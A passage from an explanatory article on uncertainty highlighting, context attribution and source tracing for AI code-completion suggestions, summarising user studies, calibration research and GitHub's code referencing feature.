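With next edit suggestions, the experiment becomes part of the context. When the programmer changes "Total including tax" to "Total before tax", the edit history records that they have just removed tax from the receipt. That change may affect the suggestion more than if the file had always contained "before tax". Deleting the receipt would also be recorded in the history. A fair comparison would send the model two requests that are identical except that one omits the phrase about tax, and repeat each several times. Programmers can't easily do this from inside an editor.

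## Highlighting the parts of a suggestion the model was unsure of

Ghost text is equally dim throughout, even though the model gave some tokens much higher probabilities than others. An editor could highlight the less probable tokens, much as a spell checker underlines doubtful words. The model already computes these probabilities, so highlighting needs no extra request, but some companies don't release the probabilities for their closed models.

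### From a probability to a mark

A token's generation probability is the probability the model gave it when it produced it. The simplest rule for highlighting compares this number with a fixed threshold:

```text
mark token xᵢ if P(xᵢ | c, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) < threshold
```

In the billing line, `pricing` had a probability of 0.74 and the next four tokens had at least 0.97. With a threshold of 0.8, the editor would mark `pricing` but not `.price_with_tax`. With a threshold of 0.7, it would mark neither. The mark at 0.8 is in the right place, because the model chose between a total with tax and one without at that token, but a programmer could easily think it meant the model was unsure of the module's name.

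Now suppose the model suggests this line for the shop's returns policy:

```python
window = 30
```

An editor that marks low-probability tokens can mark correct code and miss a mistake. For example, a model might suggest a variable that sets a shop's return period to 30 days. The variable could just as well be called `days`, `limit`, `period` or `cutoff`. If the model gives its chosen name and these four alternatives a probability of 0.2 each, the editor will mark whichever one the model writes, although nothing is wrong with it. The shop accepts returns for only 14 days, but 30 is so common in other people's code that the model gives it a probability of 0.97, so the editor leaves the one real mistake unmarked.

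The model split all of its probability among five names for the returns period, so the only uncertainty was which name to use. The number has a high probability because it is typical, but it may be wrong for this shop.

Entropy, which takes all the possible next tokens into account, does no better here. It is high when the probability is spread over many options and low when one option dominates. The five equally likely names have an entropy of 2.32 bits, while the number has about 0.19 bits if it has only one alternative, so the name would still be highlighted.

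### A test with 30 programmers

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such highlighting helps people. The completions came from OpenAI's Codex model in June 2022, so the code had more obvious mistakes than a current model would probably make.

The 30 participants worked for a large American technology company and knew some Python. Each did three short exercises from LeetCode, a site where people practise for job interviews. They had to check whether a number's only prime factors were 2, 3 and 5, convert a number to base 7, and find the most common word in a paragraph that was not on a banned list. Everyone received the same flawed completion for each exercise.

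Participants did one exercise with no highlights, one with highlights on tokens of low generation probability, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit. To identify the tokens likely to be edited, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the completions, six per exercise. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed or removed, and called this an edit model. They set the threshold for the probability highlights at 0.694 so that both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of code.

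| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

The probability highlights had no significant benefit over no highlights. Participants were almost a minute faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights, and this difference was statistically significant. They were also 40 seconds faster with the edit highlights than with no highlights, but that difference fell just short of significance. The differences in accuracy were not significant, so the gap between 30 and 50 percent could be due to chance.

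The base 7 exercise shows why the probability highlights helped so little. The completion added an extra "0" to every answer. The probability highlights fell on correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`, while the edit model highlighted only the "0". One participant said the probability highlights were "sort of on stuff that it had gotten right".

People would probably have edited many of the tokens marked by the edit model anyway, so the researchers checked what happened to the same tokens when participants saw no highlights. Participants left 53.5 percent of them unchanged without highlights and 35.3 percent with them, so the highlights seem to have had some effect of their own. People mostly ignored highlights on tokens with low generation probability, leaving 73.9 percent of those tokens unchanged, compared with 76.8 percent without highlights.

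The study's main limit is that its edit model came from people's corrections of the same completions, which made it close to an answer key. In the exercise about common words, it highlighted exactly the two tokens that needed fixing. The results therefore show the effect of nearly perfect highlighting. A tool that predicted edits to new code would make mistakes, and its users might gain much less.

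The researchers also stopped each exercise after 10 minutes. Among participants who had the edit highlights, 44 percent ran out of time, compared with 70 percent in each of the other two conditions. The cap probably made the differences in time look smaller than they were, and it lowered the accuracy figures. Of the 30 participants, 16 had never used an AI completion tool. Regular users might have learned to read the probability highlights better, or to ignore them sooner.

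Even perfect highlights cannot mark code that is missing. The base 7 completion also failed to handle a special case, and the provided tests did not check for it. Three of the nine people who had the edit highlights for this exercise submitted code with that flaw. People in the other groups did so about as often, but those three were faster on average, which may mean they relied on the marks. Several participants said they assumed unmarked code was correct. If the total in the billing line leaves out the quantity, highlights could not show that either.

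### Predicting what people will change

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest building a general edit model from the records that completion tools already collect. GitHub, for instance, measures how many of the accepted characters developers keep. With enough such data, a model could learn that people often change a number like the 30 in the returns policy but rarely change a name like `window`.

People edit code for many reasons. They may rename a variable to suit their taste, or change a line because the plan has changed. A highlight based on such edits could therefore fall on correct code, as a probability highlight can.

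A more serious problem is that an edit model can learn only from mistakes that people notice. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers could judge assertions, which are lines stating a condition that the code should meet, such as that a total is never negative. Participants judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both judgements. Assertions differ from ordinary completions, but if programmers miss errors in completed lines at a similar rate, the records will count many wrong tokens as good. The edit model would then fail to mark the kinds of mistakes that people most need help finding.

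### When 90 percent means 90 percent

Users would naturally expect a token with a probability of 0.9 to be right nine times out of ten. A model whose numbers work this way is well calibrated. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives the formal condition for perfect calibration, which must hold for every confidence level p from 0 to 1:

```text
P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p
```

For its highlights to be useful, a tool must give wrong tokens a lower probability of being right than correct ones, and calibration alone does not guarantee this. If one token in ten needs changing, a tool that gives every token a 90 percent chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but it would highlight either every token or none.

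The Brier score takes both qualities into account. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the token was right and 0 if it was wrong. Researchers often convert it into a skill score:

```text
skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score from always predicting the average rate)
```

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. The tool that always predicts 90 percent has a skill of 0, and a tool whose predictions are worse than that scores below 0.

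*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) measured how well several methods find doubtful code. GPT-4o and a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, each wrote solutions to more than 1,300 programming problems. When a solution failed its tests, stronger models looked for the smallest change that would make it pass. The study tested whether the original model's probabilities could predict which tokens would need to change.

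The models' probabilities barely distinguished tokens that needed changing from tokens that didn't. Given one of each, GPT-4o's probabilities ranked the two correctly 61 percent of the time and Qwen's 52 percent, where guessing would give 50. The skill scores were below zero, and rescaling the probabilities to match the observed error rates raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.00. This kind of rescaling keeps the tokens in the same order, so an editor that marks the ten most doubtful tokens would still mark the same ten.

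Generating the code several times worked better. Gros and Devanbu produced five more versions of each solution and scored each token by the fraction of them that contained it, so a token that appeared in three of the five scored 0.6. After rescaling, these scores had a skill of 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.17 for Qwen.

The billing line suggests one reason for the improvement. The token `_tax` has a generation probability of 0.99, but only because `pricing` came before it. If the tool starts again from `sum(`, the model will choose `pricing`, and so `_tax`, in only about 74 percent of the versions. Repeated generation therefore reveals doubt about the whole phrase, not just its first token. It would still mark the harmless variable name `window` and would usually miss the 30.

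The other promising method was a probe, a small trained component that reads a language model's internal activity and estimates which tokens will need changing. Probes scored slightly higher than repeated generation overall, but when Gros and Devanbu trained them on the other sets of problems and tested them on code from real GitHub projects, their token-level skill fell to 0.03 or less. Repeated generation still scored about 0.17 there. The extra versions can be generated at the same time as the original, but they need more computation, and an editor might have to show the code first and add the marks a moment later.

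These experiments use hidden tests as the full definition of what the user wanted, so the results apply to errors in code for a stated task, not to goals that nobody has written down.

### Confidence in programs that fail

Token probabilities are no better at showing whether an entire program will work. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) studied four open code models with seven to eight billion parameters. On one set of problems, the average token probability was 0.962 in CodeLlama's correct programs and 0.956 in its incorrect ones. On a harder set, the incorrect programs had the higher average, at 0.956 compared with 0.943 for the correct ones.

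An average could hide a few very doubtful tokens, so Rathnasuriya and Yang also looked at the least probable tenth of the tokens in each program. On the harder set, the average probability of these tokens was 0.602 in CodeLlama's correct programs and 0.730 in its incorrect ones. A highlight with a fixed threshold would probably have marked more of the code in the correct programs than in the incorrect ones.

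The study tested 17 measures of uncertainty, including entropy and disagreement between several versions. For each combination of model and problem set, the best measure ranked a failing program as riskier than a working one 60 to 70 percent of the time, and no measure was best for every combination. The models tested are much smaller than the leading ones, so the results might not apply to the model behind a commercial editor.

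Rathnasuriya and Yang also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. In OpenCoder, this tuning raised the average token probability in failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92 but did not clearly improve how well failures could be told from successes. If an editor kept the same threshold after such an update, its users would probably see fewer marks and might conclude that the code had become more reliable.

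The number of marks may also depend on the programming language. Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, measured how well models predicted the code in 2,254 files from GitHub. Shell scripts were consistently among the hardest to predict and Java was among the easiest. A fixed threshold would therefore probably mark more tokens in a shell script than in a Java file, even if both were equally correct, though the study used existing files and did not test suggestions directly.

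*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that most earlier research tested models' confidence on general tasks or on whether code works, with little attention to whether it is secure. A line that lets an attacker into a database can be very common in public code and pass every ordinary test.

### What people want beside the mark

Sun and colleagues showed workshop participants a mock-up with a wavy underline beneath each line for which the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Participants thought the underlines would help direct their attention, but they also wanted to know why the model was unsure and what other code it had considered. One wanted a reminder of the request behind the line, so that they could ask themselves "what was it trying to do?" and reword the request if necessary.

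Some also asked what kind of doubt the underline stood for, since code can be correct but slow. Others suggested that the tool display a question when the model was unsure. In the billing example, the question could be whether the total should include tax. The programmer's answer would settle the matter without an explanation of how the model had made its guess.

People disagreed on how much detail to show. Some of Sun and colleagues' participants wanted red, yellow and green zones or a percentage. Almost all the programmers in the later experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues disliked exact numbers, and one said that 80 and 90 percent felt much the same. Several liked the idea of darker and lighter shading. The programmers also disliked a single score for the whole suggestion, because it would not help them find the error.

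When the model was very uncertain, they preferred to see no suggestion at all. The editor Cursor follows a similar policy. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how training can teach a model to suggest code only when the user is likely to accept it. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

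```text
0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25
```

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p, its estimate of the chance of acceptance, is above 25 percent. Users don't see this estimate, so a suggestion at 26 percent looks the same to them as one at 95 percent.

*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) is an assistant that gives users much of what the workshop participants had asked for. At each token, it takes other tokens the model considered and has the model finish the line with each one. A second model then describes how each version differs from the original and rates how much the difference matters. HiLDe combines these ratings with the token probabilities to decide what to highlight. It normally wouldn't highlight a choice between variable names, because that doesn't change what the program does. In the billing line, HiLDe could highlight `pricing`,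 show the version that starts with `item.price` and explain that this version leaves out tax.

In a test with 18 people, most of them students, participants wrote code with 31 percent fewer security flaws with HiLDe than with an ordinary assistant that used the same completion model. In a task that involved storing passwords, the ordinary assistant kept suggesting the same weak method, and every participant using that assistant submitted insecure password storage. HiLDe's list included stronger methods and explained the difference.

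With HiLDe, participants spent an average of 76 seconds on a suggestion before accepting it, compared with 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant. That may be reasonable for code that stores passwords, but it would be far too slow for most inline suggestions. The researchers chose tasks in which the model was likely to write insecure code, so the improvement could be smaller in everyday work. Because HiLDe showed highlights, alternatives and explanations together, it's unclear from the test how much the highlights contributed.

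Some participants had not thought about security until they saw the alternatives. One said that HiLDe "helped me better realize my intent instead of express my intent". A model can't infer from the code a decision the programmer hasn't made yet, but highlighting that part of the suggestion can prompt the programmer to decide.

### What a mark can reveal about intent

A generation probability is accurate information about one small part of how a suggestion was produced, because the software used that number to pick the token. An edit model predicts how people will edit the code, and its highlights could be the same whichever model wrote it. In the experiment with 30 programmers, the helpful highlights came from the edit model and contained no information about the code-writing model's own uncertainty, though that hardly matters to someone who wants to find mistakes.

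Neither kind of mark is much help to someone who wants to know how the tool inferred their purpose. A highlight on `pricing` shows that the model gave some probability to other tokens, which might have led to a total without tax or to the same total written differently. A list of alternatives would show which, but not what in the code made the model more likely to include tax.

The model can also be confident about the wrong purpose. Suppose the programmer needs `order_total` to leave out tax because a customs form will use it too, but has not written this down anywhere. The receipt and the import both suggest that the total includes tax, so the model might give `pricing` a probability of 0.97. The editor would then show the incorrect line with nothing marked.

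## Highlighting the parts of the user's code that shaped the suggestion

The programmer needs a total without tax, because a customs form will also use it, and would want to know what in the file led the model to include tax. An editor could highlight the code that mattered most, such as the import or the words "including tax" on the receipt. It would choose what to highlight using attribution, which scores how much each part of the context contributed to the suggestion. Of all the transparency features, this one comes closest to answering "how did it know?", as long as the scores accurately reflect what influenced the model.

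Sun and colleagues showed workshop participants a mock-up of such a display. The user selects part of the generated code, and the tool shades the input text in yellow, more strongly where the model's attention was greater. Participants expected this to help them understand how the model worked and how to change their input. One said, "It's what trains me as the user to use the AI better". Some wanted to select a whole line or function instead of an arbitrary stretch of text, to edit a suspicious part on the spot, or to see a written explanation beside the colours.

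Participants were reacting to a mock-up, so the study shows how they hoped to use the highlights but not whether the highlights would have improved their edits.

### Three ways to compute attribution

The model already produces attention weights as it writes a suggestion. Each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can read and takes more information from those with larger weights. A tool can add up the weights that each token received. Choosing which weights to add is difficult because a model with 32 layers and 32 heads in each has 1,024 sets of them for every new token. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* that researchers have not agreed on a method. Some use only the first layer, while others add up all the layers.

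Gradients measure sensitivity. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, xᵢ, before processing it, and the gradient shows how quickly the output would change if those numbers changed slightly:

```text
score of token i = ∂P(suggestion) / ∂xᵢ
```

Gradient methods score every token with one forward and one backward pass through the model. But the scores are based on tiny changes, and may not predict the effect of a large one, such as deleting a comment. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to gradient methods in general.

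The removal method deletes part of the context and asks how probable the same suggestion is now. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, give the simplest version, called leave-one-out:

```text
score of part i = log P(suggestion | full context)
                − log P(suggestion | context without part i)
```

A positive score means the part made the suggestion more likely, and a negative score means it made the suggestion less likely. The model doesn't generate any new text, so this method avoids the random variation that makes trial edits in the editor hard to interpret. The tool also deletes text from a saved copy of the prompt, so the editor can't respond to the change by choosing different snippets.

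### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. That year, Jain and Wallace often found different attention weights that gave a text classifier almost the same prediction, and concluded that the original weights did not reliably explain the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so swapping in new weights afterwards for one input at a time isn't a fair test. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

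Both papers studied older networks with simpler attention than a transformer's. In a transformer's later layers, the activity at one token's position also contains information from earlier tokens, so a large weight on the end of the import line might reflect information about the module's name. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show that a comment such as `# before tax` made tax less likely.

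*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* analyses a simple attention-based model mathematically and finds that its attention weights give quite different results from post-hoc methods. It concludes that the post-hoc methods, despite their limitations, can capture more useful information.

The best argument for attention weights is that they describe a real step in the computation, as they did in Gao and colleagues' string circuit. Even there, the researchers confirmed their explanation by disabling the circuit rather than relying on the weights alone. It would be sensible to use attention weights to choose which parts of the context to test by removal.

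### When two clues say the same thing

Removal has a serious problem of its own. Suppose a programmer has written this:

```python
import statistics

# Median order value for the monthly report
def median_order(totals):
    return
```

The model suggests `statistics.median(totals)` with a probability of 0.60. The probability falls to 0.58 when a tool deletes the comment, and also when the tool restores the comment and changes the function's name to `order_figure`. Removing both clues lowers the probability to 0.05, even though each appears to have almost no influence when tested alone.

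Either clue was enough on its own, so removing one at a time didn't show how much the suggestion depended on them. The drops from the two single removals add up to 0.04, while removing both causes a drop of 0.55. Gradients can fail in the same way, because slightly weakening one clue makes little difference while the other remains.

Editors create this problem when they include recent edits in the prompt. After the programmer changes the receipt to "Total including tax", the phrase appears in both the current file and the edit history. Deleting either copy leaves the other in the prompt.

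A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, handles the overlap by averaging a clue's effect over every order in which the tool could add the clues. If the comment goes in first, it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.58. If it goes in second, it raises it from 0.58 to 0.60:

```text
score of the comment = (0.53 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.275
```

The comment and the name each score 0.275, for the full total of 0.55. These scores correctly identify both clues, but a programmer might conclude that deleting the comment would lower the probability by 0.275, when the real drop is 0.02. Showing "either of these is enough" would be more useful than showing two separate scores.

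In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveller who turns left after two people say to turn left and a third says to turn right. They think a good explanation would mainly credit the first person, because the second added nothing new. Their scoring method, RISE, counts only the information that the rest of the context does not already supply. But they also prove that two exact copies of an instruction both score zero, so the first person would get no credit either. The zero scores are correct for someone who wants to know whether deleting one copy would change anything, but they don't explain why the traveller turned left.

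Clues can also work only in combination. *RepoShapley* (Huo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an interface, which declares what some code can do, and the separate code that implements it. A snippet containing one may be useless without the other. Leave-one-out detects such a pair because removing either snippet spoils the effect. Adding each snippet alone to an otherwise bare prompt would suggest that neither matters. Leave-one-out misses the two "median" clues, but each has a large effect when added alone. A tool that ran both tests would catch both kinds of pair with about twice the computation, though it could still miss larger groups.

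Much of the context may have no influence on the suggestion. In *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the ten snippets that best matched each unfinished piece of code by shared words and tested each one alone. Only 15 percent of the snippets made the correct completion clearly more likely, and 5.6 percent made it less likely. With a small code model, leaving out the harmful snippets raised the share of exactly correct completions from 47.3 to 50.0 percent. Leaving out the neutral ones kept the share almost the same, at 47.0 percent.

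An editor that listed every snippet it had sent to the model would therefore show mostly irrelevant code. The test measured the probability of the correct answer, which an editor doesn't have, so a tool that explains suggestions would have to measure the probability of whatever the model wrote, even when it is wrong.

A suggestion may also come from the model's training, as the field name in `order.items` could. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a way to separate the influence of context from that of training using leave-one-out scores. The method ignores negative scores, divides each remaining score by their total, and credits a part of the context if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of parts. But the shares add up to 1, so at least one part qualifies whenever any score is above zero. If deleting an irrelevant snippet lowered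 the probability of `items` from 0.900 to 0.899 and no other deletion lowered it, the rule would credit that snippet. An editor would also need to set a minimum effect size.

### Agreement with programmers

Researchers have often judged attribution methods by whether they mark the words a programmer would mark. In the largest study of this kind on code generation, first posted in 2023, Kou and colleagues used 1,138 short Python tasks. Two experienced programmers marked the important words in each task description, an average of 7 out of about 30, and a third programmer checked 164 of the tasks. The researchers then applied up to twelve attribution methods to six models. Six of the methods used attention weights, four used gradients and two changed the input.

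The researchers found consistent misalignment between the models and the programmers. On a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the highest score for any model and method was 0.48, for CodeParrot, which solved fewer than 4 percent of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 67 percent. When the researchers replaced words with likely alternatives to see how its code changed, GPT-4's agreement with the programmers was the lowest of the six models, between 0.04 and 0.17. Its agreement was among the highest when they used SHAP, a popular tool that estimates Shapley values from a sample of deletions. So the ranking of the models depended on the attribution method, and close agreement with the programmers did not indicate that a model was good at solving the tasks.

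The study also examined 211 incorrect solutions and found that five attention patterns could explain 57 of them, or 27 percent. In four of the patterns, the model had missed words describing a condition, a property, an operation or a type of data. In one task, for example, strings had to have an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but the model's code required at least one "b". The model had given little attention to the phrase "followed by zero or more".

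In the fifth and most common pattern, with 25 cases, the model focused on the right word but misused it. Asked for the nth Bell number, a mathematical quantity, one model focused on "bell" and then wrote code for a factorial. Highlighting "bell" would have been accurate but wouldn't have revealed the error. Missed words account for only 32 of the 211 errors, or 15 percent.

The explanations covered 31 percent of the errors by CodeGen, the weaker model, but only 3 of GPT-4's 39 (8 percent). The researchers judged by inspection whether a pattern fitted an error. They did not test whether making the model attend to the missing words improved the code, so the explanations behind the 27 percent are plausible but untested.

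In a separate test, 22 students rated highlights from one method of each kind on a scale from 1 to 7. They most wanted to see SHAP's highlights in real work, rating them 5.04, compared with 4.56 for gradients and 3.48 for attention weights, and they thought SHAP best matched their own attention. But on the full set of tasks, the same model's gradient highlights overlapped more with the words the programmers had marked than SHAP's did. Even after seeing the highlights, 14 of the 22 students said they lacked trust in the model. Some wanted to know which part of the input had produced which part of the output, much as in Sun and colleagues' mock-up.

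None of this shows which method was the most faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that faithfulness concerns what the model does, not what a person would do with the same input. If a model ignores the comment about the median and relies entirely on the function's name, a faithful display would highlight only the name. Most programmers would probably mark the comment too, so a display that wrongly included it would be less faithful but more plausible, meaning that it would agree better with people.

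Tracking programmers' eyes instead of asking them to mark words doesn't solve this problem. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared SHAP scores for six models with eye-tracking records from 27 programmers. Both the models and the programmers were summarizing Java code. No pairing of a model with a gaze measure showed a significant correlation on more than 22 percent of the 68 pieces of code. The models' summaries were also no better when the SHAP scores matched the programmers' gaze more closely. The experiment can't show whether the models worked differently from people or SHAP failed to measure what influenced the models.

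### Testing whether the highlights are faithful

A better test changes the highlighted code and observes the model. Two common measures are:

```text
comprehensiveness = P(full context) − P(context without the marked parts)
sufficiency       = P(full context) − P(only the marked parts)
```

A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score because removing the marked code makes the suggestion much less probable. It also has a low sufficiency score, which measures how much probability the suggestion loses when the model sees only the marked code.

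In the median example, suppose that removing the import lowers the probability to 0.40, and that keeping only the comment out of the three clues gives 0.38. The rest of the prompt stays the same throughout:

| Marked part | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Probability with only it | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
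| Import | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Comment and name | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A tool that can mark only one part must choose between the import, which scores higher on comprehensiveness, and the comment, which scores higher on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines such reversals and notes that they create a practical problem for developers and auditors. The choice should probably depend on what the programmer wants to do. A programmer who wants the suggestion to stop appearing needs to know what to delete, which is closer to comprehensiveness, while one who wants the same suggestion in another file needs to know what would be enough to produce it.

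Both measures also depend on the model responding sensibly to incomplete input. Deleting only the function's name leaves `def (totals):`, which is not valid Python. The probability may then fall because the code looks broken, not because the name was important. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore adds to its definition of faithfulness the condition that the model was trained on inputs with the same kind of changes. Whole snippets are probably safer to remove than single words, since completion models already receive prompts with different selections of snippets.

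*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME, a similar tool, tend to do well on faithfulness tests and give more comprehensive explanations than attention-based methods. This supports SHAP and LIME, but the comparison gives them an advantage because both the tools and the tests work by removing input.

Two conference papers from 2026 applied such ideas to code. Roy, Roy and Roy (2026), in *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?*, say that existing methods often give unstable or inconsistent scores on code. They compared their own method, CoScoreX, with six established ones on four models, measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They describe its results as competitive and stable, and say its main strength is finding small sets of tokens that do well on sufficiency. CoScoreX relies partly on examples from the opposite class, such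 as safe code when the model has labelled something unsafe. Completions have no single opposite, so the method would need changes to explain them.

*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas et al., 2025) presents CodeQ, a framework for finding patterns across thousands of outputs. For each token the model predicts, CodeQ starts with an empty context and repeatedly adds the token that most increases the probability of that prediction, stopping when the small set it has added is enough for the model to make the same prediction. It then groups the tokens in these sets into categories such as loops, punctuation and identifiers.

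The researchers call this method of choosing tokens faithful by design, but it guarantees only something like sufficiency. In the median example, it could select the word in the comment and then stop, because the function's name would add only 0.02. A programmer who deleted the highlighted comment would still get the same suggestion. The researchers also had to train their models further on text with missing words to handle incomplete input, so the explanations describe the retrained models.

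Grouping the tokens reduced the entropy of the explanations by 46 to 52 percent, which Khati and colleagues take as evidence that the categories reveal real structure. But merging items into groups can never increase entropy and usually lowers it, so a comparison with random groups would have been more convincing.

They also found that their small completion model, with 110 million parameters, relied on structural features such as indentation far more often than on loops or conditions. In one set of prompts, structural tokens appeared in its explanations about 69,000 times per trial and loop tokens about 260 times. These are raw counts, and code contains far more indentation than loops. When loop tokens appeared, their median probability score was higher, at 0.092 compared with 0.064.

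In a survey, 37 researchers and students marked the tokens they thought were responsible for an output. The overlap between their choices and CodeQ's was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation, where 1 would mean identical sets. These scores again measure plausibility. However, 89 percent of participants thought CodeQ could help improve models through further training. An average over thousands of outputs is more useful for that purpose than for explaining one line to a programmer.

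### What an editor would need

Leave-one-out needs one extra run of the model for each part of the context. Exact Shapley values need a run for every possible combination of parts, which means 1,024 runs for ten parts. SHAP makes the calculation feasible by sampling, but Khati and colleagues estimate that it still takes about 3,048 runs to explain one prediction from 500 tokens. Huo and colleagues replaced most of the runs with a simple formula but still found their procedure too slow to use while someone is typing.

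Liu and colleagues made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster by reusing calculations from the unchanged start of the prompt, removing whole paragraphs before testing individual sentences, and using a smaller model to estimate the scores of a larger one. Scoring could then take a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response. They tested this on question answering with models of about 70 billion parameters. Completion models are often much smaller, so substituting an even smaller model saves less time. The method also still doesn't detect when two clues overlap.

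The extra computation is a much smaller obstacle if the editor explains suggestions only when users ask. If they asked about one completion request in a thousand and each explanation took 20 model runs, the total number of runs would rise by 2 percent. The server could do all 20 runs at once, so the highlights might appear almost as quickly as a new suggestion. The editor would also need a way to show influences outside the programmer's code, such as the standing instructions at the end of Copilot's prompt.

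Closed models are mainly an obstacle for outsiders. GitHub can read the attention weights, gradients and probabilities of its own models, so it could build a highlighting feature or let independent researchers test one. Without that access, an outsider can only change the input and compare the new code with the old, as Kou and colleagues did with GPT-4 in their word-replacement test. That comparison can miss an influence too small to change the code.

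## Tracing a suggestion to existing code

Highlighting the programmer's own code cannot explain a suggested name like `items`, which the model may have learned from other people's code. The programmer may want to know whose code it was.

The "source" of a suggestion can mean a file in the user's own project, such as `pricing.py`, where the name `price_with_tax` came from. It can also mean public code that contains the same text as the suggestion, or the training examples that made the model likely to write it. A copy of the prompt shows which project files the model received, and a text search can find matching public code, but the influential training examples are much harder to find.

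People easily confuse where a suggestion came from with what public code it matches. In *AI license log*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user complained that the editor was attributing suggestions to outside sources when they "clearly are from code already in my project". Both attributions could be right. The model may have copied from the project, and the project's code may also match something public, perhaps because an earlier programmer pasted it in.

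### Why people want a source

Questions about training data ranked only eighth in the workshops, but the answers can determine whether a company may use a suggested line. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, an American appeals court's ruling on Copilot, Judge Miller (2026) describes one of the most common conditions in open-source licences, that anyone who copies the code must include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. A programmer who doesn't know that a suggestion is a copy can't comply. The notice also credits the author, which some authors care about more than the legal terms.

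A link also helps people learn. When GitHub made code referencing generally available, it wrote that developers like to explore the project that a piece of code comes from and see who else has worked on it.

Security is another reason to trace a suggestion to existing code. Guo and colleagues found that models often reproduce known bugs word for word, and a link to the original project could lead to the fix. The programmer would still have to look for it, because the links in GitHub's sample logs point to one specific version of each file and would not show later corrections.

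### How GitHub's code referencing works

A code reference is a notice that a suggestion matches existing public code, with a link and any licence found. According to GitHub's documentation, the process for an inline suggestion is roughly this:

1. The model writes a suggestion.
2. Copilot takes the suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, and compares them with an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com.
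3. If there is a match and the user or their company has chosen to block matches, Copilot discards the suggestion.
4. If the settings allow matches, the programmer can accept the suggestion as usual.
5. When the programmer accepts it, Copilot adds the links and licences to a log.

The search has to be fast. GitHub gives it 10 to 20 milliseconds to look through an index of billions of files.

The reference arrives after the programmer has accepted the code, so it can't help them decide whether to accept it. To see it in VS Code, they also have to open the Output panel and choose the right log from a menu. Copilot Chat instead puts a link to the matches with its reply.

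GitHub suggests testing the feature by typing `function fizzBuzz()` and accepting the suggestion, which will usually match public code. FizzBuzz is a beginner's exercise that prints numbers but replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz" and multiples of 5 with "Buzz". One of GitHub's sample log entries lists two matching files, one with an unknown licence and one under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright and licence notice. Another sample includes a file under GPL-3.0, which requires anyone who distributes software containing the code to release that software under the same terms.

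A programmer who gets both kinds of licence for the same few lines can't tell from the log which one applies, if either does. Knowing which file came first would help. In *Preview*, its pre-release announcement of the feature, GitHub promised that users would be able to sort matches by licence and commit date. The sample log entries show when the programmer accepted the suggestion but give no date for the matching code.

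Copilot doesn't check code the programmer wrote or suggestions they have changed. It also doesn't search private repositories or code hosted outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the search can miss recent code or return links to files that have been moved or deleted.

GitHub says that matches typically occur in less than 1 percent of suggestions. The other suggestions may also draw on particular people's code, because the search looks only for fairly long stretches of matching text. The suggested part of the billing line has about 50 characters. To reach 150, Copilot would have to include neighbouring code with names like `order_total`, and a public project is unlikely to contain the same combination. The programmer would therefore see no reference, even if the model had learned `order.items` from public code.

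### What a match can and cannot prove

GitHub's announcement gives an example of a match that needs no copying:

```javascript
const root = ReactDOM.createRoot(document.getElementById('root'))
```

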